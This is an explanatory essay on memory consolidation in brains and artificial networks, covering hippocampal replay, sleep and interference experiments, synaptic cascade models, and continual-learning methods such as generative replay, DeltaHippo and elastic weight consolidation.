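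In the fitted equations, the hippocampal trace loses half its strength in about three days for rats learning a food preference from another rat, 14 days for the frightened rats, 20 days for the monkeys and almost two years for people. But each fit has five adjustable numbers, and Kim and Fanselow's experiment supplies only eight group averages to fit. The equations show that the account can produce such curves, but not that the brain works this way.

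The human figure comes from patients who had received electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a similar amnesia. They answered questions about television shows that had run for a single season. The treatment may affect more than the hippocampus, and the patients' severe depression may have kept them from learning about the most recent shows. The years of memories lost by patients with hippocampal damage also support this figure, although some researchers disputed whether the gradient exists.

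### Multiple trace theory

Multiple trace theory, the main rival to the traditional account, explains the same gradient without supposing that detailed memories ever leave the hippocampus. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed in 1997 that the hippocampus lays down a new trace of an event each time a person recalls it. On their view, old memories survive partial damage to the hippocampus better because they have more traces. Unlike detailed memories, general facts can be stored independently of the hippocampus, because the neocortex can extract what many traces have in common.

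This could produce a gradient. For example, if damage destroys half of all traces at random, a recent memory with one trace has a 50% chance of surviving, while an old memory with five traces has a 97% chance of keeping at least one. If the damage destroys every trace, both memories are lost.

The theories therefore make different predictions about what happens when the hippocampus is completely gone. CLS theory treats memory for events and for facts alike, so even a detailed memory of one party could eventually become independent of the hippocampus if the hippocampus had reinstated it often enough. Multiple trace theory predicts that such a memory would vanish however old it was, leaving at most a bare outline. It also predicts that a healthy person's hippocampus will be active during vivid recall of an event from long ago, whereas the traditional account predicts that its role will shrink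 with time.

Much of the evidence for a gradient can't settle the question, because an animal can freeze in a familiar chamber or choose the right object without reliving an event, and the television test measured knowledge of facts about shows. Kumaran and colleagues, though they defend CLS theory, acknowledge evidence that the details of an event can keep depending on the hippocampus and nearby cortex for as long as a person remembers them. That is a large concession to multiple trace theory, but it doesn't affect the argument about penguins, which concerns how general knowledge enters the neocortex.

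### When new knowledge fits the old

A different challenge came from rats that seemed to consolidate memories far too quickly. In *Schemas and Memory Consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) taught rats to find food in an arena with several landmarks. Each of six flavours, tasted in a start box, signalled a different place to dig. The rats took weeks to learn the six flavour-place pairs. The researchers then replaced two pairs with new ones, each combining a new flavour with a place close to an old location.

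The rats learned the new pairs in a single session. Two days later the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of them. Those rats still remembered both the old and new pairs but could not learn any more, so the hippocampus had been necessary for the initial learning. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned slowly again. Tse and colleagues concluded that the rats had built a schema, an organized body of knowledge into which new facts could quickly fit.

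Critics replied that the changes in the first two days might be synaptic (or cellular) consolidation within the neocortex, not a transfer from the hippocampus. In *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), the rat researchers rejected this reading and described experiments that could settle it. In both readings, the neocortex holds a usable memory within two days. *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011) supports early neocortical involvement. When rats learned new pairs, genes associated with changes at synapses became much more active in part of the prefrontal cortex, and drugs targeting that area could prevent both new learning and recall.

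The network can also learn quickly when a new fact fits what it already knows, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with a theory built on a slow neocortex. The penguin had contradicted what the network knew about birds, and nobody had tested a new fact that fitted. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) taught the same network about either a trout that resembled the fish it knew or a cardinal that resembled the birds it knew. With focused learning, the network learned either one quickly and with very little interference. The penguin again took longer and caused more interference, at the same learning rate.

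A second simulation compared typical animals with impossible ones, such as a plant that is also a fish. After five rounds, the average error on the key outputs had fallen from 0.81 to 0.47 for the typical animals but only from 0.86 to about 0.83 for the impossible ones. To find out why, McClelland divided the total change in the first layer of weights by the sum of the separate changes made along the way. A ratio of 1 means every change went in the same direction. The ratio was 0.93 for training that included a new typical animal, but 0.27 for the impossible ones because most of the changes cancelled out.

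The network has a milder form of the same problem with the penguin. Learning that a penguin is a bird but swims and doesn't fly pulls its internal representation towards both the birds and the fish. Since neither position gives all the right answers, the network also has to change the weights it uses for every other animal. It doesn't have to do this for a cardinal, whose representation fits among the birds. Contradictory facts are therefore slow to learn and, without interleaving, likely to damage old knowledge.

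Most new facts are a mixture of the two. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) analyzes simplified networks mathematically and splits a new item into a part that existing categories can describe and a part that needs a new distinction. The network can learn the first part quickly without rehearsing anything else. The second part needs interleaving, but mainly with similar items. For example, to learn about an odd bird, the network has to rehearse other birds but not trees. This makes the theory more plausible for brains, which could hardly replay everything they know each time they learn something.

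Kumaran and colleagues therefore revise the theory to say that neocortical learning must be slow only when new information conflicts with old, and that its speed depends on what the neocortex already knows. They also suggest that surprising or emotional events get extra replay. Under the averaging rule, a child who has met many friendly dogs would barely adjust after meeting a vicious one. Extra replay would give the attack more weight than a single encounter among a hundred. They suggest that the same process could run out of control in post-traumatic stress disorder, where a single terrible experience comes to dominate.

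In this theory, consolidation can change old knowledge as well as protect it. If human values were stored like knowledge about birds, which is a large assumption, people would absorb experiences that fit those values quickly and contrary ones slowly. But contrary experiences could still change the values if they were frequent or powerful enough.

### What the theory assumes about the brain

The simulations give a good computational reason for having two systems. A store that keeps patterns separate has limited capacity and generalizes poorly, but it can immediately learn what a network with overlapping patterns has to learn slowly. This arrangement works provided that something then mixes the new patterns with the old ones. A language model's weights resemble only the slow system. The simulations don't prove that two systems are the only solution, or that brains evolved this one.

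The link to real brains rests on further assumptions. In their 1995 paper, McClelland and colleagues treated the hippocampus as a "black box" that delivered the right training examples, rather than simulating it. They acknowledged that the usual method for calculating weight changes in networks looks biologically unrealistic, although more plausible methods exist. They also presented old material to the simulated neocortex at a steady rate, whether or not the hippocampus was intact, though there were no data on whether this happens in brains.

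The theory's weakest point is its account of where the old material for interleaving comes from. Interleaving protects knowledge only if examples of it keep recurring, but if the theory is right, much of what an adult knows is too old for the hippocampus to hold. The examples might come from everyday life, from reminiscing, or from the neocortex itself during sleep. Kumaran and colleagues still listed the choice of memories for interleaving as an open question 21 years after the original paper.

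There is some hint that unvaried practice can harm the neocortex. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich told McClelland and colleagues that highly repetitive hand or limb tasks made neurons in the relevant sensory areas respond more and more alike. Control of the limb broke down, a condition called focal dystonia. Practicing varied exercises could correct it in both monkeys and people.

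## Does replay protect old memories in brains and networks?

Interleaved learning needs old material, and in CLS theory replay provides it. In brains, replay is the reactivation of activity patterns from past experience, mostly during rest and sleep. There is good evidence that replay helps animals keep what they have just learned. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, it would also have to protect what they learned long before, and the evidence for that comes mainly from simulations.

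### What replay looks like in the hippocampus

As a rat runs through a maze, neurons in its hippocampus called place cells each fire in their own part of the maze, so the order of firing traces the rat's path. According to *Recurrence of task-related electroencephalographic activity during post-training quiet rest and sleep*, these patterns return later while the animal rests or sleeps, together with replay in the neocortex.

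Most replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronized activity. Chen and colleagues describe neurons in CA3 firing together and sending a large wave of input to CA1, the next region of the hippocampus. Inhibitory neurons there organize the activity into a ripple of 100 to 250 cycles per second. Most ripples last no more than a tenth of a second, so replay runs much faster than the original experience. This compression may help learning, because many synapses change only when two neurons fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

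Replay can run forwards or backwards, and it occurs in both waking and sleeping animals. Direct evidence in people is scarcer because collecting it usually requires electrodes inside the brain. Chen and colleagues report that recordings from such electrodes show compressed replay during non-REM sleep (the stages without rapid eye movements), and that stronger and more precise replay predicts better memory the next day.

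### Interrupting and prolonging ripples

To test whether ripples improve memory, researchers detect each one as it begins and cut it short with a pulse of electricity or light. Doing this during sleep after training markedly impairs rodents' spatial memory. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, the same kind of disruption made it harder for rats that already had a schema to learn new pairs quickly, though the study included only four rats.

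*Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* describes an experiment in which longer ripples improved memory and shorter ones impaired it. Rats had to alternate between the side arms of a maze, with a 20-second wait before each choice. The researchers shone light on genetically modified neurons as each ripple began, which roughly doubled its length. These rats chose correctly more often than rats that received the light after a random delay. But the rats were awake and only had to remember which arm they had visited last, so the result supports a role for ripples in short-term memory and planning more than in overnight consolidation.

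Neither intervention isolates replay. Hongyu Chang and Wenbo Tang (2025), in *Window to the soul*, note that replay occupies only a small fraction of ripples, so blocking ripples also blocks a lot of other activity. *The Engram's Dark Horse* describes a further objection based on timing. In rodents, replay falls off quickly after sleep begins, whereas systems consolidation can take weeks or longer.

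### Old and new memories in a sleeping mouse

In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025), Chang, Tang and colleagues studied how a sleeping brain might replay old and new memories without mixing them up. Mice sleep with their eyes open, so the researchers could watch their pupils, which widened and narrowed about once a minute during non-REM sleep. Recent experiences replayed mostly while the pupils were small, and older ones mostly while they were large.

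The mice had learned which hole in a board hid a sugary reward. During a two-hour sleep afterwards, the researchers blocked ripples either only when the pupils were small or only when they were large. Mice that lost small-pupil ripples couldn't find the reward when they returned to the board, while mice that lost large-pupil ripples found it as well as before. In another version, the mice spent several days learning one location and then learned a new one. Blocking small-pupil ripples impaired memory for the new location but not the familiar one.

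This is strong evidence that new memories depend on ripples at particular moments of sleep, but much weaker evidence that old memories depend on replay at all. The natural test would be to block large-pupil ripples and see whether the mouse forgets a familiar location as it learns a new one. Chang and colleagues report that blocking these ripples had no effect on behaviour, but *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes this as a result about newly learned information. Old memories might need replay only over many nights, or they might not need it.

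Theorists had suggested that the brain interleaves old and new memories at random, but these mice replayed them in separate stretches. The stretches alternated within about a minute, so the sleeping brain still interleaved old and new memories over the course of a night.

*Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans* (Dash, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial parallel in people. The researchers recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 25 volunteers learning a sequence of movements. Replay during waking rest clustered in periods when the volunteers' pupils were small. The researchers didn't interfere with replay or compare new memories with old ones.

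### Does sleep make human memories harder to disturb?

Müller and Pilzecker's idea of consolidation implies that consolidated memories resist interference. If sleep consolidates memories, learning something similar should damage them less after a night's sleep than after a day awake.

Ellenbogen, Hulbert and colleagues (2009), in *The Sleeping Brain's Influence on Verbal Memory*, tested this with 45 people, who memorized 60 word pairs such as "blanket" and "village" in either the evening or the morning. Twelve hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake, they tried to recall 20 of the pairs. Then they learned new partners for the cue words of another 20 pairs ("blanket" with "rubber") and tried to recall both the old and new partners. The sleepers recalled 16 percentage points more of the pairs without new partners than the people who had stayed awake, and 27 points more of the original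 pairs whose cue words had new partners. Learning the new partners lowered recall of the original pairs by 10 points for the sleepers and 21 for the people who had stayed awake.

Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, repeated the experiment with 97 students and the same word pairs. The sleepers again remembered more before the interference, but this time, after learning the new partners, their recall fell slightly more than that of the people who had stayed awake (17 points against 15). Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, instead repeated an earlier study that Ellenbogen's team published in 2006. They tested 120 people over Zoom, in four groups, and found that sleep did protect memories against interference.

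| Experiment | People | Recall without interference (sleep / awake) | Sleep advantage | Recall with interference (sleep / awake) | Sleep advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellenbogen and colleagues | 45 | 81% / 65% | 16 points | 71% / 44% | 27 points |
| Bailes and colleagues | 97 | 73% / 62% | 10 points | 56% / 48% | 8 points |
| Abel and colleagues | 120 | 97% / 95% | 2 points | 78% / 54% | 25 points |

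A weakness of the successful replication is that both groups recalled almost everything without interference, because they had practised each pair until they got it right three times. When everyone scores about 95%, a test can't show how much stronger the sleepers' memories are. Interference lowers the scores enough to reveal the difference, so sleep can seem to protect against interference when it has only made the memories stronger. Abel and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It doesn't explain the 2009 result, where scores had room to rise, but that study had less than half as many people as the failed replication.

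Abel and colleagues calculate that three earlier studies, including the one by Bailes and colleagues, had enough participants to detect the effect. None found it. The other two used different material, such as pictures. Abel and colleagues conclude that the question is still open and call for a joint experiment by several laboratories.

There is better evidence that people remember more after a night's sleep than after a day awake. *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* (2025) found this again for word pairs in preregistered experiments, although sleep didn't help people learn a new set. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined studies from five decades and found that losing a night's sleep after learning harms memory by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may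 be smaller.

Even if sleep reliably helps memory, replay may not be the reason. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* explains that people learn almost nothing new while asleep, so new learning interferes less with their existing memories. However, its experiments on remembering where information came from fit active consolidation better than reduced interference. None of the three interference experiments measured replay.

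They also show that people can avoid catastrophic forgetting without sleep, at least for a day. The participants who had stayed awake learned a conflicting set of pairs and still recalled about half of the original pairs. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost essentially all of its first list in the equivalent task.

In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does*, Barsky, Morgan and Stickgold (2025) tried to reactivate a memory in people who were awake. The volunteers learned to predict sun or rain from combinations of cards, each linked to the weather only by a probability. Two hours later, some saw each combination once more and counted the cards. Among the 69 people analysed, those who had this reminder and no interference did no better at the final test than before, and their score fell by 0.9 points. In an earlier study by the same team, a 90-minute nap had improved performance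 on the task.

The comparison is limited because the 2025 study had no sleep group of its own and counting cards once only weakly resembles a night's replay. In that study, learning a second set of cards lowered scores by 6 points in people who had just had the reminder, but by less than 1 point in people who hadn't. Reactivation may therefore make a memory temporarily easier to damage, as research on reconsolidation suggests. However, the groups had only 17 or 18 people each, and the 6-point drop was barely significant.

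Playing sounds during sleep is a more direct way to test reactivation in people. If a volunteer heard a sound while learning where a picture belonged, playing it again during deep sleep may reactivate that memory. A well-known experiment from 2009 found that this reduced forgetting, but later analyses suggest a smaller effect. In *Reactivating memory, replicating science*, Beitner and Feld (2026) describe a replication in which more than 13 laboratories aim to test over 600 people. They were still collecting data in March 2026.

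### How simulated sleep fits two memories into one network

Simulations can show how replay might protect an old memory even when a new one uses the same neurons. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) simulated a small piece of neocortex connected to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps generate sleep rhythms. When one simulated neuron fired just before another, the synapse from the first to the second grew stronger, and any synapse in the opposite direction grew weaker.

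The researchers trained groups of neurons to fire in the order A, B, C, so that stimulating A alone would make B and C fire too. They then trained the same groups in the order C, B, A. Each run of the new sequence weakened the connections that stored the old one, and enough training erased the old sequence.

In simulated sleep, the network received no input, and its neurons alternated between silence and bursts of activity. During the bursts, fragments of both sequences replayed spontaneously because both still had some strong connections. In a sequence that shared no neurons with another, a connection grew stronger if it replayed in more than half of the bursts and weaker if it replayed in fewer. A process like this amplifies small differences. Where the connection from A to B was slightly stronger than the one from B to A, sleep could strengthen it further, and elsewhere the connection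 from B to A could become the stronger one. The two memories ended up sharing the same neurons, each with its own subset of connections, and the network recalled both better than before it slept.

Sleep has to come before new training destroys the old memory, because replay depends on the connections that store it. A weakened sequence can still replay and recover, but once its connections are gone, spontaneous activity no longer reproduces any of it, so replay can't strengthen it.

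In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a network that controlled a simulated forager. In task 1, the forager had to collect horizontal pairs of food particles and avoid pairs on one diagonal. In task 2, it had to collect vertical pairs and avoid pairs on the other diagonal. The score was the share of collected patterns that were rewarding, so chance was 0.5.

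After learning task 1, the network scored 0.70 on it. After training on task 2 without a break, it scored 0.69 on task 2, but its task 1 score fell to 0.52, about chance. When the researchers interrupted task 2 training with a period of sleep after every 100 movements, the network finished with 0.70 on task 1 and 0.68 on task 2. This was at least as good as training on the two tasks mixed together (0.68 and 0.65), although the network was never given task 1 again.

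During sleep, random signals drove the middle layer of neurons, and each neuron's average firing rate matched its rate in earlier training. These rates could have carried information about task 1. The researchers tested this by giving firing rates from task 2 to a network that had never trained on that task. The network learned nothing about task 2 during sleep, so sleep could preserve only tasks that a network had already learned.

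Golden and colleagues explain the result in terms of the many sets of weights that solve each task. The two-weight network from the discussion of gradient interference illustrates this. Any weights that add up to 1 solve task A, and any weights with *w*₁ = 0 solve task B. One step of training on B moves the network from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.5). Suppose sleep then restores A's output by raising both weights equally, to (0.475, 0.525). Repeating these two steps gradually leads to (0, 1), which solves both tasks. Uninterrupted training on B instead leads to (0, 0.5), where the network has no record that A's output was ever 1.

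Neither model has a hippocampus, so they show that a slow-learning network could rehearse its own memories. This is useful to CLS theory, whose weakest point is explaining where old material comes from once the hippocampus has lost it. There is some biological support for replay outside hippocampal control. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* found such replay in the striatum of mice, a region involved in learning skills. But the forager slept as often as it trained, while people stay awake for about 16 hours at a time. The models therefore don't show that a day awake would put a memory in a real neocortex at risk, or that a night's sleep would save it.

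### Replay as an algorithm

In machine learning, replay means retraining a network on old examples, real or artificial, while it learns something new. The simplest version stores some of the original examples with their correct answers and mixes them into the new training data. Developers can use the same method to preserve a model's refusals, by keeping some of the safety examples. The method is effective, but it requires access to the old data, which a company may have deleted or have no right to keep.

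Pseudo-rehearsal does not require storing the old training data. Before training on a new task, the computer feeds the network random inputs and records the network's outputs. It then mixes these input-output pairs with the new task's examples during training, which discourages changes to the network's earlier outputs.

How well rehearsal works depends heavily on the choice of inputs. After learning task A, the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5) outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Rehearsing that pair alongside task B would lead to the solution that keeps both tasks. But if the random input happens to be (0, 1), the network outputs 0.5, and rehearsing that pair only holds *w*₂ at 0.5. Training then ends at (0, 0.5), as it would have without rehearsal.

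Generative replay is meant to produce better inputs. A second network learns to imitate the old data, for example by drawing digits like those in the training set. A copy of the main network, saved before the new training, usually supplies the answers. Brain-inspired replay instead generates compressed internal patterns, like those in a network's middle layers, so it doesn't have to draw every pixel. Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, object that this method is implausible for a brain because it keeps a separate copy of the generator after each task.

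| Form of replay | What it stores | What selects the material | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Original inputs | A sampling rule, often random | Labels stored with the inputs |
| Pseudo-rehearsal | Random inputs and the network's answers | Chance | The network before new training |
| Generative replay | A network that imitates old inputs | Random sampling from that network | Usually an earlier copy of the main network |
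| Brain-inspired replay | A generator of internal patterns | Random sampling from the generator | Usually an earlier copy of the main network |
| Replay in brains | Synapses that can recreate past activity | Partly reward, sensory cues and waking ripples | No known separate store of answers |

The brain replays experiences selectively. According to *To Replay, Perchance to Consolidate*, reward can change how much replay occurs, and so can sounds played during sleep. *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* found that when mice stopped to consume a reward in a maze, ripples occurred after some runs but not others, and the runs around those ripples were the ones that continued to be replayed in later sleep. Such a system would favour experiences that mattered to the animal, whereas random sampling favours whatever was common in the old data.

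Jun and colleagues built a version closer to CLS theory. A slow network learned to compress and redraw handwritten digits, with two of the ten digits introduced in each of five stages. A fast memory stored the compressed codes for 5% of the images from the first stage. When given random noise, the fast memory settled on a stored code, and the slow network turned it back into an image to practise on. After the last stage, a separate classifier recognized the correct digit in 89.7% of the redrawn images, compared with 67.8% without replay and 95.6% when the network had learned all ten digits together.

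The combination worked best with about equal amounts of old and new material. It needed no labels for replay, which brings it closer to biology, but its task was easier than naming the digits. Handwritten digits are a very simple test, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a language model.

### Protection without replaying earlier tasks

Networks can also retain old learning without seeing old examples again. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, tested the method DeltaHippo on classification tasks in which new categories arrived in batches. In one task, a language model had to name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and the city where they died. It learned 40 relations in eight batches and had to choose among all the relations introduced so far.

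After ordinary fine-tuning on the first of eight batches, Llama 3.1 8B answered 97.5% of that batch's questions correctly. After the second batch, it answered none of them correctly, and it ended with an average of 37.6% across all eight batches. DeltaHippo raised this average to 77.4%. Training a model normally on the first batch and then freezing everything except its output layer gave 66.9%.

DeltaHippo has a phase that Kim and Choi call sleep. After each batch, the model rereads that batch's own training data without changing its weights. A separate memory records the directions in which the inputs to each layer varied. During later training, it shrinks any update along a recorded direction by the factor

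*f* / (*f* + μλ).

Here λ measures how strongly past inputs used the direction, μ grows with the amount of earlier experience, and *f* is a noise level. If μλ is nine times *f*, the update shrinks to a tenth of its size. The full method adds a check for new categories that resemble old ones, but most of the benefit comes from the restriction on directions. "Without replay" means that the model never returns to earlier batches, although it reads each batch twice.

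In experiments on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, Kim and Choi rotated the recorded directions but kept all the strengths the same, and the model's performance on old batches collapsed. It also collapsed when they let the weights move in their usual direction and matched only the size of DeltaHippo's updates. As in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the updates mattered more than their size.

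The smaller model also did better with DeltaHippo (71.6%) than with the better of two generative replay methods (52.6%). Kim and Choi made this comparison only on their two smallest language models. DeltaHippo's records for an eight-billion-weight model take up 11 to 12 gigabytes after eight batches, far more than the sentences themselves.

In the runs that collapsed, accuracy on the earlier categories fell by 80 to 82 points, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still tell those categories apart almost as well as before. Much of the old knowledge had survived, and the new training had mostly broken the link between the model's internal representations and its answers.

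Kim and Choi present DeltaHippo as inspired by the hippocampus, not as a model of it. They tested it on tasks with clear boundaries and a fixed set of correct labels. Refusing harmful requests lacks both, because a model must recognize endlessly varied requests and can decline them in many acceptable ways.

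## How do synapses protect old learning, and what have networks copied from them?

Replay protects an old memory by reactivating it. A brain could also protect a memory by making the synapses that store it harder to change, which is the idea behind synaptic consolidation. Engineers have built a version of this into artificial networks by identifying the weights an old task depends on and keeping them near their old values.

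### How a change in a synapse becomes lasting

Long-term potentiation has an early and a late form. In slices of hippocampus, one short burst of high-frequency stimulation strengthens synapses for about three hours. Three bursts, ten minutes apart, strengthen them for at least eight hours, the usual length of such an experiment, and in living animals the effect can last for months. *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture*, which gives these figures, reports that the extra bursts make the change last longer but don't make it larger.

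The late form requires new proteins. A neuron makes many of these in its cell body, which can be tenths of a millimetre from the synapse that needs them, and the neuron has many other synapses. *Synapses tagged, memories kept* explains that proteins delivered to the wrong synapses would stabilize the wrong connections.

The synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis proposes that stimulation leaves a temporary chemical tag on a synapse, and that only tagged synapses capture the passing proteins that make their changes last. According to *Behavioral Tagging*, a tag usually lasts less than two hours, stays at the stimulated synapse, and doesn't require new proteins. *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP* adds that the neuron may make the proteins before or after the tag appears. A weakly stimulated synapse could therefore keep its change if something else triggered protein production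 at about the same time. In principle, a striking event could preserve memories of trivial things that happened shortly before or after it.

Even captured proteins wear out. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) gives the example of CaMKII, which helps to strengthen synapses and lasts about 30 hours. Francis Crick suggested in 1984 how a synapse might store a memory for longer than its molecules last. If most of the molecules at a synapse are switched on, they switch on each new one, and if most are off, new ones stay off, so the group keeps its state even after every molecule has been replaced.

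### Do the synapses that store a skill survive?

Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's input branches. Spines usually grow as their synapses strengthen, so researchers can follow these changes under a microscope. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, tracked spines in the cortex of living mice. As the mice learned, they gained some spines and lost others, and those whose spines changed more improved more. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* reports that a fraction of the new spines persisted for weeks, and that mice with more of these lasting spines performed better.

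Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016) took this work as a model for protecting artificial networks. They emphasized that the enlarged spines survived while the mice learned other tasks, and that the mice still had the original skill months later. One would expect this if the spines held the skill, but a correlation can't show that they did.

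In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested whether a learned skill depends on recently strengthened spines. They gave mice an engineered protein that collected in those spines and made them shrink under blue light. After the mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, the researchers shone the light on the motor cortex. The mice lost the skill, but *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that they performed as well as before on a different task they had learned earlier. The marked spines were concentrated in 10% to 20% of the neurons, with about 100 on each, according to UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*.

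The two skills shared some synapses. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that when mice that had learned the rod then learned to walk along a beam, more than half of the spines strengthened by the beam task hadn't been strengthened before. The rest had already grown stronger during rod training. A brain therefore still needs a way to stop one skill from damaging another where they share synapses.

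The skill was also only a day old when the researchers shrank the spines, according to *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*. The causal evidence therefore concerns a new memory, while the evidence that lasting spines preserve a skill for months is correlational.

It is also possible that the light hid the skill without erasing it. The engineered protein works by activating a molecule called Rac1. *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory* describes an experiment in which researchers activated Rac1 in the hippocampal neurons that had been active during training. The mice's memory got worse at once, but three days later it had partly or fully recovered. (This experiment affected whole neurons, not just their strengthened spines, so the two results may not be comparable.)

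How long spines last varies by brain region. In the mouse hippocampus they survive for only a few weeks, about as long as the animal's memory of events, according to Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold*. CLS theory would predict this, since it describes the hippocampus as a temporary store.

### Why simple synapses forget

A calculation shows that synapses acting as simple switches would perform very badly in a brain that never stops learning, which may be why real synapses need all this machinery.

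Suppose that each of *N* synapses is either weak or strong. A new memory calls for some to be strong and the rest weak, and each synapse responds with probability *q*. The trace of the memory is then about *qN* synapses in size. Later memories change synapses at random, so after *t* of them the chance that a given synapse has escaped is e^(−*qt*), and the trace has shrunk to *qN*e^(−*qt*). Those random changes also create noise of about √*N*, just as the number of heads in *N* coin tosses varies by an amount that grows with √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about

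*q*√*N* · e^(−*qt*).

The memory is lost when this falls to 1, which happens after ln(*q*√*N*)/*q* further memories.

With a million synapses and *q* = 0.1, the ratio starts at 100 and the memory survives about 46 later ones. Slower synapses, with *q* = 0.01, keep it through about 230, but the ratio starts at only 10, which illustrates the stability–plasticity trade-off. The memory can survive at most about 368 later ones, at *q* ≈ 0.0027, but the ratio then starts at only 2.7, so the memory is barely readable even when new.

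Adding synapses does little to extend a memory's life. With *q* = 0.1, a thousand times as many synapses would let the memory survive 81 later memories instead of 46. In *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) estimate that chance activity alone gives each synapse an opportunity to change about every five seconds. If synapses changed at every opportunity, a million of them would hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion for about a minute.

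Theorists had missed this in the 1980s because their models let synapses grow stronger without limit. Fusi recounts that the flaw became apparent when a team led by Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Real synapses are also limited, to perhaps 26 distinguishable strengths. Having *m* strengths instead of two can make a memory last up to *m*² times as long, but only if strengthening and weakening balance almost exactly. Even then, adding more synapses helps very little.

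(The older models could also fail catastrophically, in a different sense. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, explain that a Hopfield network, the best known of them, can hold about 0.138 random patterns per neuron. Beyond that it loses all its memories at once, and the cure is to let old ones fade. The networks that McCloskey and Cohen trained forgot long before they ran out of room.)

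### Synapses with hidden states

The cascade model of Fusi and colleagues keeps two synaptic strengths, weak and strong, but gives each a series of hidden levels. A synapse at the top level always switches when an event pushes it toward the other strength. The chance of switching halves with each level down, so at the fifth level it is 1 in 16. A strengthening event leaves an already strong synapse strong but may move it down a level, which makes it harder to weaken later. A synapse that switches goes to the top level of the other strength, where it can easily switch back.

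At any moment, then, some synapses are easy to change and others are stubborn. The easy ones give a new memory a strong start, and the stubborn ones preserve what is left of it. The memory no longer fades exponentially. In simulations with *n* levels, the signal-to-noise ratio was close to

12√*N* / (5*n*(1 + *t*^(3/4))).

For a million synapses with 15 levels each, this formula starts at 160 and reaches 1 after about 860 memories. The simple synapses with *q* = 0.1 started at 100 and reached 1 after 46 memories.

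In the paper's example, a million synapses with slower forgetting could hold a memory for about 14 hours, compared with 30 seconds for simple synapses. The 14-hour figure leaves out the constants in the formula. Including them reduces it to about 72 minutes, which is still more than a hundred times as long.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on the cascade by letting a synapse's hidden states act back on its strength. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, so strengthening the synapse adds liquid there and weakening it removes some. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide as the last, so a change spreads along the row more and more slowly.

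Liquid can also flow back. If a synapse has been strengthened many times, its larger beakers are full, and they gradually refill the first beaker after a weakening event. In one simulation, weakening lasted in a synapse that had been strengthened 5 times but wore off in one that had been strengthened 50 times.

A memory in this model fades as 1/√*t*. When it becomes 100 times older, its signal falls to a tenth, whereas in the cascade formula it falls to about a thirtieth. Fusi compares how performance grows with the number of synapses in each model:

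| Synapse | Starting signal-to-noise ratio grows as | Memory lifetime grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, quick to change | √*N* | log *N* |
| Simple, slow to change | Does not grow | √*N* |
| Cascade | √*N* / log *N* | √*N* / log *N* |
| Benna–Fusi | √(*N* / log *N*) | *N* / log *N* |

All of these are upper limits. They assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse, and memories that have nothing in common. The Benna–Fusi model also does much worse when strengthening and weakening are out of balance. It can reproduce some known features of memory, such as the benefit of spacing out repetitions, but so could other models. Benna and Fusi therefore proposed a sharper test, in which experimenters would strengthen and weaken a real synapse at random a thousand times or more and measure how its strength correlates with its earlier values. In their model, the correlation falls linearly with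 the logarithm of time.

Fusi suggests that the fast beakers could be in the hippocampus and the slow ones in the neocortex, rather than all being in one synapse, with replay carrying changes between them. Synaptic and systems consolidation would then use the same solution at two different scales.

### Elastic weight consolidation

In these models, a memory's chance of survival doesn't depend on how much it matters. To make a network keep a particular skill, one has to protect the weights that skill depends on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues do this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which they derive from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

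Training a network can be seen as a search for the most probable weights, θ, given the data. If the data come from task A and then from task B, and the two sets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log *p*(θ | A, B) = log *p*(B | θ) + log *p*(θ | A) − log *p*(B).

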